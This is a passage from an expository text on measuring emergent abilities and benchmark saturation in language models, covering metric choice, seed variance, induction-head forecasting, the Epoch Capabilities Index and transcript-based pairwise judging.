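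They also looked at BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reports in one annotated list used either exact-match scoring or multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, since they would then dominate the list even if the choice of metric made no difference. Nor does it mean that only 8% of the jumps are real, because 92% is the share of reports that used these metrics, not the share of jumps that vanished on re-scoring.

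Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had shown a jump in multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in networks that improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, by counting a success only when a network classified several characters in a row correctly. They say their results don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

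A smooth curve under a metric that gives partial credit can mislead too. A model that learns only how many digits an answer should have will reduce its edit distance without learning to add. The Brier score has a similar weakness. For a question with four options, it is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's four probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that picks an option at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so a model can halve its score by learning to spread its probabilities evenly, without getting better at finding the right answer.

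### Jumps at a fixed loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made that point about the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a reply to the mirage argument. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models in complete runs of different lengths. They plotted the scores against loss on the training text rather than against model size.

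Models of different sizes then fell on the same curve. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, every model scored near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability given to the right option and with the Brier score. Both measures showed the same turning point. Before that point, the Brier score improved but was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability.

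So scoring answers as right or wrong can't be the only cause of the late rise. The question format could still be a cause, because both re-scored benchmarks are multiple choice, the format in which Madaan and colleagues saw MMLU jump at around 800 billion tokens. A model that can't yet match an answer to its letter will give the right letter a probability of about 25%, however finely the tester measures it. GSM8K isn't multiple choice, so it is a better candidate for a real transition, but the continuous re-scoring did not include it.

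Scores also rose gradually, not suddenly, once the loss fell below 2.2. A tester with closely spaced checkpoints would see scores stay at the floor for a long time and then rise at an ordinary pace. The 2.2 threshold is specific to one mixture of English and Chinese text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so models with other training data would have a different threshold.

Small models trained to recall earlier sequences behaved similarly in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025). Larger models learned the skills after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes learned them at about the same loss. The smallest model was an exception on one measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review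 of research on how models work internally, takes the same view.

### How luck can produce a jump

The developers of BIG-bench introduced two measures of how suddenly a score rises. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them as

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one level to the next. I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes before the lowest. One large step greatly raises the mean of the squared steps but barely affects their median, so a jump lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness. The table gives both measures for two invented series.

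| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10% | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% | 90% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Jumping | 10% | 12% | 11% | 89% | 91% | 90% | 2.3 | 40.5 |

In the smooth series, every step is 16 points and I is 80, so both measures are 80/16, or 5. In the jumping series, I is 81 and the steps are 2, −1, 78, 2 and −1. The squares of these steps have a mean of about 1,219 and a median of 4. Dividing I by the square root of each gives 81/34.9, or about 2.3, for the measure that uses the mean and 81/2, or 40.5, for the one that uses the median.

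Breakthroughness mostly reflects how flat the rest of the curve is, so even a small jump can produce a high value. If a score stayed at exactly 10% for five levels and then rose to 12%, the median step would be zero and the breakthroughness infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula to search BIG-bench for jumps and treated a high value only as a hint.

Both series in the table could come from the same models. Suppose that every training run either fails and scores about 10% or succeeds and scores about 90%, and that the share of successful runs rises by 20 percentage points per level, from 0% at level 1 to 100% at level 6. Averaging many runs at each level gives the smooth series. A tester who trains only one run per level will see a single jump 61% of the time, at a level decided partly by luck. The other 39% of the time, the score will rise, fall and rise again, and the tester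 may blame the evaluation for the fall.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by training far more copies than usual.

| Task | What they varied | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, tested on sequences twice the training length | width or depth of the model | 250 |
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | width or depth | 200 |
| MMLU | model size, or share of MMLU questions in the training data | 80, or 20 for some mixtures |
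| Turning statements into questions | depth, or share of sentences that teach the correct rule | 80 |

On all four tasks, the scores of runs that differed only in random seed formed clusters at some settings. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size. The average over all runs rose more smoothly, because the share of successful runs and their typical score were both growing. However, successful runs appeared abruptly once the model had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Models therefore need a minimum size for the skill, but a tester with one run per size would probably overestimate it.

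In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the researchers widened the model. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but the average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. In the grammar task, three-layer models scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0% because they had learned a wrong rule. An evaluation is correct if it ranks one of the six-layer models that scored 0% below a three-layer model.

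Training large models 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained them further on news mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy was near or above 25%. Guessing a letter earns 25%, so a model that scores 0% isn't answering with a letter. The clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a copy had relearned the answer format.

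The clusters didn't come from right-or-wrong scoring, because the loss on the answers was also clustered for MMLU at 10% and for the grammar task. In both cases, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster. The loss on the training text showed only one smooth cluster. This limits how useful the fixed-loss result is to a tester, because two runs with equal loss may still differ in whether they have the skill.

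It is unclear how many real benchmarks behave like this. Most of the models were tiny or had a reset layer, and when Madaan and colleagues completed ten training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the final scores were within a few points of each other on most benchmarks. Clusters are most likely where success depends on learning one particular rule or format.

### When the model itself changes

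*When* a skill appears during training also depends on luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to predict that 9 came next. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, at very different points in training, while some smaller models never did. The probability of the right token stayed tiny and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

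A leap in the probability of the right token doesn't by itself prove that the model changed suddenly. Probability is a continuous metric, but it changes little near 0 and 1 even when the log odds change steadily. If the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 3 at every checkpoint, from −9 to 3, the probability goes from 0.01% to 0.2%, 5%, 50% and 95%.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment on the model's *attention heads*, the parts that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. The researchers fed the prompt to the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded where each head attended. They then forced heads in the checkpoint just before the jump to attend to the same places. Changing the 16 most influential heads this way gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance. The prompt and the scoring stayed the same, so the jump came from a change in the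 model, and a good evaluation should show it.

The result covers simple skills in small models, one prompt at a time. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different points, so scores on a benchmark with hundreds of questions would rise more gradually than performance on any single prompt. The important heads overlapped between prompts almost five times as much as expected by chance, which suggests that the method found a shared mechanism.

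### A warning before the jump

A tester may be able to predict a jump if the skill depends on a part of the model that forms earlier. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with *induction*, the skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears once and "Ada" appears again later. A *previous-token head* in an early layer adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "Lovelace" carries the record "Ada". A second head, in a later layer, searches for tokens with that record and finds "Lovelace".

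Howe examined public checkpoints from five Pythia runs and two generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. In each family, the previous-token head formed before the copying skill appeared. After 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token score was 0.37, about ten times its starting level, but repeating a random sequence lowered the model's loss on it by only 0.02. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, repetition lowered the loss by 9.7, making the right token about 16,000 times as probable. The amount of training text doubled between these two checkpoints, so the true rise may be less abrupt than it looks.

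All five Pythia runs acquired the skill at the same checkpoint, so there were no differences in timing to predict. Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in seed and measured them much more often. They acquired the skill after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The step at which the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold predicted the order of the runs almost perfectly (Spearman correlation 0.977), and came a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had already begun.

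To test the rule for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms in these models. But in an artificial language where knowing the previous token was useful for its own sake, the head formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm in every one. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time removed the false alarms.

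Howe also fixed the rule in advance and tested it on fresh runs. The rule predicted when the skill would appear, within its stated interval, in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new language. Changing the learning rate or batch size lengthened the delay between the warning and the skill by up to about 2.3 times. The warning still came about 84% of the way to the skill, and a revised rule based on that fraction was right in all five runs of a further test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all other evidence for internal warnings is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism and then looked for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. Howe made predictions in advance, but only for one skill, whose mechanism researchers already knew.

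The precursor may itself form suddenly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed how a simplified one-layer model learns to copy the previous token, the first half of the induction mechanism. With standard attention, their theory predicts a discontinuous change as training data increases: at about 300 examples in their setting, the most favoured pattern switches from attending to every token equally to attending to the previous one. Trained models showed a matching sharp drop in loss. With a simpler form, called linear attention, the copying pattern develops gradually. These results are compatible with Howe's forecasts, which rely on the order in which two parts form and don't require either to form slowly.

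In Howe's measurements, the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model reached 0.93 soon after the jump but had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. If the model's copying declined too, a sound test of copying should give the later checkpoint a lower score. The tester should confirm the loss in the model's behaviour, because the induction score tracks only the strongest head and several heads may have come to share the copying. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that models keep the skills they gain. This held in their runs, but the Pythia model shows that it is not a safe general rule.

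### An order for checking a jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, considers a claim of emergence stronger if it survives changes of metric, question group and prompt and a check of the mechanism. For a graded series, the checks can run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score the same outputs again with a continuous metric, preferably one based on log-probability, and add questions if the scores before the jump are near the floor. If the curve becomes smooth and is better than a model with no knowledge could manage, the original metric caused the jump.
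2. Ask the same questions in another format, and plot easy and hard questions separately. If the jump moves or disappears, the model probably had the knowledge already and learned late how to express it.
3. Train more seeds at the levels on either side and plot every run, because an average can hide both clusters and jumps. Three seeds are often too few. If 30% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and ten runs only 3% of the time.
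4. Add checkpoints around the jump by resuming training from the last copy before it. If the rise spreads evenly over the new checkpoints, the original series was too sparse. This can cost less than new seeds, in which case it should come first.
5. Look for a change inside the model, and transfer it to the checkpoint before the jump. If the skill appears early, the evaluation was right to jump. If nothing happens, the tester may have transferred the wrong part, since a sharp change in behaviour can also come from many parts that each grow slowly.

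## Released models as reference points when scores saturate

The graded series used in experiments so far all stop well below the strongest models. Companies rarely publish checkpoints of those models, so outsiders can't build a series that reaches the top of the range. To see how a benchmark behaves there, they have to use the finished models that companies release and estimate each model's capability, mostly from scores on other benchmarks.

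### One curve for each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Epoch AI, gives each released model a single level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, because few people run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 242 models, according to its *GPT-5.2* page.

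The method applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimates these together with the models' capabilities by finding the values that best fit the known scores. It can then compare two models that only have scores on different benchmarks, as long as other models have scores on both benchmarks, which establish their relative difficulty.

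The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but over only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating similar models near 145, while WeirdML can distinguish models across a wider range of capability.

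Epoch AI also publishes a 90% interval for each model's level. The table shows a selection from 2026.

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

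The estimates are most precise for models a little below GPT-5 and less precise at both ends. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 explains only part of this pattern. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two, but GPT-4o is close to 130 and its interval is still twice as wide as o3's. At the upper end, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of one another, with intervals about 6 points wide, so their order is uncertain.

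The index also needs benchmarks that the strongest models haven't yet mastered. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would be left out of the index.

Harder benchmarks postpone this problem, but nobody can draw the upper part of a benchmark's curve until some models score that high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks of late 2025 was far above the capability of any existing model, but warned that these estimates were probably too high because almost all the scores came from the flat lower end of the curve. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest. On its second version, the best score in Epoch AI's database is now 100%, and the best model has an index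 of 173.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As with the θ scale, this holds only if we assume the logistic formula. *General capability*, an essay on how to plot AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where 15 points needn't mean the same increase in intelligence everywhere on the scale.

### Whether one number is enough

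Giving each model a single level assumes that a better model is better at everything. This works fairly well, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted scores account on average for about 81% of the variation in the real ones (R² of 0.81). Some of the errors follow a pattern by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several do worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tend to do the reverse. In a series that includes both families, some pairs of models would therefore change places depending on the benchmark, even if neither benchmark is faulty.

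Epoch AI also compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories measured separate abilities, the correlation should be higher within categories than between them. With so few benchmarks, a couple of noisy ones could explain the reversal, but the result doesn't support the idea that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

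One possible explanation is that most benchmarks respond to whatever improves as models grow. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that estimates of general capability often stand in for model size. Social scientists usually explain scores by hidden abilities plus measurement error, but their models ignore size. Computer scientists use size or compute to predict scores, but their models leave no room for the quirks of individual benchmarks. Kearns combines the two in a *structured capabilities model*:

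capability = w × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

adjusted score = loading × capability + the benchmark's own error

The adjustment removes the points expected from guessing and stretches the ends of the scale. The loading is how strongly a benchmark depends on a capability. The full version has several capabilities, each with its own w. If two models both have 7 billion parameters and one is consistently better at logic puzzles, the difference appears in their deviations. If a model does badly on just one benchmark, perhaps because of an odd answer format, the error term can account for the low score.

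Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). It fitted better than a model of hidden abilities alone, even after a penalty for complexity, and the dominant general factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws.

These results don't show that general capability is just model size. In an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns reviews, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Larger models also tend to be more capable, so a good measure of capability should rise somewhat with size. A neatly rising curve doesn't show which ability a benchmark measures, as with HellaSwag in the E2LM competition.

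The structured capabilities model is hard to apply to the strongest AI models because companies seldom disclose the parameter counts it requires. It also leaves out differences in training data and post-training. The leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025 because its tests didn't cover newer models' reasoning or their ability to carry out tasks on their own.

### How common saturation is

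Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation. They call a benchmark saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest attainable score. They call it *stagnated* if the leading models are indistinguishable at a lower score. Stagnation roughly corresponds to a plateau on a calibration curve.

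Their measure uses the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Fourteen benchmarks reached 0.9.

This measure covers only the first half of the definition. Researchers rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling, so the measure uses the best score so far instead, which the best model reaches by definition. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is 0.93. If they score 40% and 38%, the index rises to 0.98, although most of the questions remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their index can be high at low scores, so some of the 29 benchmarks may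 have stagnated rather than saturated.

The count also depends on how the researchers handle the number of questions. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, so 400 questions count as 20. With all 400, the index for scores of 95% and 93% would drop from 0.93 to 0.24, which they call low. When they used the full number of questions on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (Spearman correlation 0.92). Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

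Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated by this measure, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference could easily be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

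### Estimating ability from correct answers

When a model answers every question correctly, its transcripts still show how it reached the answers, including its visible reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether these transcripts can distinguish between models when scores no longer can.

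The researchers recreated saturation using past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release, then used seven or eight from one half-year as references to estimate the capability of eight models from the next. The main test covered models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all got it right. The researchers used the remaining, harder questions only to measure each model's true capability, on an item response scale.

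The researchers estimated a new model's capability from up to 100 saturated questions per subject, using only transcripts that ended in a correct answer. In their best method, *pairwise judging*, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same question and decides which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favours one position.

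The next step is a calibration. For pairs of reference models, whose capabilities are known, the researchers fit a line:

log odds of winning = k × difference in capability

They then compare the new model with each reference and read the difference from the line. Suppose k is 1 and a new model wins 73% of its comparisons with a reference at 0.5. The log odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which puts the new model at 1.5. If k were 0.5, because the judge was worse at recognising the stronger model, the same 73% would put it at 2.5. The final estimate combines the comparisons with all the references and pulls the result somewhat towards their average.

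The researchers compared pairwise judging with a baseline that assigns every new model the average capability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared error of each method, and the error of pairwise judging as a share of the baseline's. The last column gives this share under the strictest definition of saturation, which requires every reference model and new model to get a question right.

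| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judging | Share of baseline | Share, strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |
| All | 1.37 | 0.26 | 19% | 49% |

Overall, pairwise judging reduced the error from roughly 1.2 units of capability to 0.5, which cut the squared error about fivefold. Three cheaper methods did much worse. Measuring features such as length and hedging words gave an error of 0.86. Turning the text into a list of numbers for a statistical model and asking a judge to rate each transcript from 1 to 10 each gave an error of 1.01.

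The last column covers only questions on which every model succeeded, because weaker models still failed some questions under the main definition. With this restriction, the advantage shrank to about half the baseline's error and disappeared in science. It held up best in coding and cybersecurity, probably because two models can complete the same long task in very different ways.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. The study's overall capability estimates, which differ slightly from the ones it tries to predict, give a rough idea of how much this matters in coding. A forecaster who knew the eight new models' average and predicted it for each of them would have had a squared error of about 0.6 in late 2025 and 0.1 in early 2026. Pairwise judging had errors of 0.17 and 0.11, so it clearly separated the new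 models from one another in late 2025. In early 2026, it did no better than this forecaster, but its estimate of how much models had improved had to come from the transcripts.

In one example from the study, two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the stronger model's answer, regardless of which answer came first, because it derived the result instead of recalling it. The judge didn't notice a mistake about a sum of squares in the derivation, so it may have been responding to the presence of a derivation. A judge that does this may be right about most current models, but a developer could easily train a weak model to write derivations.

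Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, which makes the method harder to use where it would help most. Removing the reasoning from transcripts raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, and by a similar factor in cybersecurity and science. Even with all reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline in a coding test for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

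### When the new models are of a different kind

The method failed on reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer and were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. When the researchers used models from late 2024 to judge the mathematics of models from early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models. The estimates for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Over all eight models, pairwise judging did slightly worse than the baseline.

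Chemists call a similar problem a *matrix effect*. If a laboratory calibrates an instrument with standards prepared in pure water and then measures a blood sample, proteins and salts in the blood can weaken the signal, so the same concentration gives a lower reading. Better readings of the water standards don't correct this. In the transcript study, the references and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, were all ordinary models. The value of k came from comparing ordinary models with one another, and it no longer held when one of the two models being compared was a reasoning model.

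When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error fell to 3.37, still far above that for ordinary models, so the longer text was only part of the problem. The drop could also have been due to chance. The method based on simple features did even worse, with an average squared error of 578 in mathematics. One of its features is transcript length, and it probably extended a trend from the older models to transcripts far longer than any of theirs.

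The new models were also much stronger than the references, so the failure could have come from extrapolating too far up the scale. Two results suggest that this was not the main cause. In the main test, the error of pairwise judging didn't grow with a model's lead over the best reference, although there were too few models to rule out a modest effect. In science, models two half-years away from the references had a larger error than models one half-year away (0.59 against 0.14), whether they were newer or older. If strength were the problem, the older, weaker models should have been easier to place. The type of model seems to matter more, and it changes as release dates move away from those of the references in either direction.

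The error can be much larger when the references are much older than the models being tested. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Within a set of references, losing the strongest models reduced accuracy much more than losing the weakest. An evaluator using this method therefore has to keep replacing the references with newer models.

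The researchers test each calibration by leaving out one reference model at a time and estimating its capability from the others, but this check would not have revealed the problem. In late 2024, the references included no reasoning models, so a calibration could pass perfectly without showing whether it worked for reasoning models. After reasoning models joined the references, the error in mathematics fell to 0.27 for late 2025. It rose again to 0.57 for early 2026, above the baseline's 0.41, so adding new references did not solve the problem permanently.

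Reasoning models also made forecasts based on the Epoch index less accurate. A straight line through the leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated those of the following year. Epoch AI calculates that the best ordinary models improved by 6 index points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. Only the forecast was wrong, though. The index still placed the new models sensibly once their scores were available, whereas the transcript method was meant to work without those scores.

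### Checking levels that come from scores

Observing released models shows how benchmarks behave with systems that people use, including the strongest. It can reveal that one benchmark disagrees with the others, as with the Claude and Gemini models, but it can't reveal a fault that all the benchmarks share, because the models' capability levels come from the same kind of scores. Suppose a developer trains a model on material resembling every benchmark in the index, and all its scores rise as if its capability had grown by 5 points. Its index also rises by 5 points, and every score still lies exactly on its benchmark's curve. If the material resembled only one benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark would stand out. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for benchmarks in this way, and cites some evidence that those who release their models' weights do so more aggressively.

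For the same reason, the median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its own benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are good. The transcript study has a similar limit. Its "true" capability comes from the harder questions in the same benchmarks, so it shows that transcripts can predict scores on those questions, but not that the questions measure useful ability in science or cybersecurity.

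Comparing the index with an outside measure gives stronger evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The index predicts the logarithm of this length with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data is 0.62, so combining benchmarks evidently removes some of their individual quirks. But METR's figures also come from test tasks, mostly in software, and could share some weaknesses with the benchmarks.

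Families of released models offer a check that doesn't start from scores, because when a developer trains several sizes in much the same way, the larger ones should usually be more capable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, have index values of 87, 102, 107, 113, 116 and 119, so all 15 pairs are in order. Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, have values of 98, 106, 105 and 114. One of the six pairs is reversed, but only by one point, which is well within the uncertainty.

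These families are small graded series, and a tester could plot their scores on any one benchmark in the same way. But both stop below 120, more than 50 points short of the best model. Nearer the top, GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions have values of 156, 149 and 146, the order their names suggest. However, a product name is weaker evidence of relative capability than a known parameter count. The gaps between these three models are also too wide to test whether a benchmark can separate the four closely matched models around 162.
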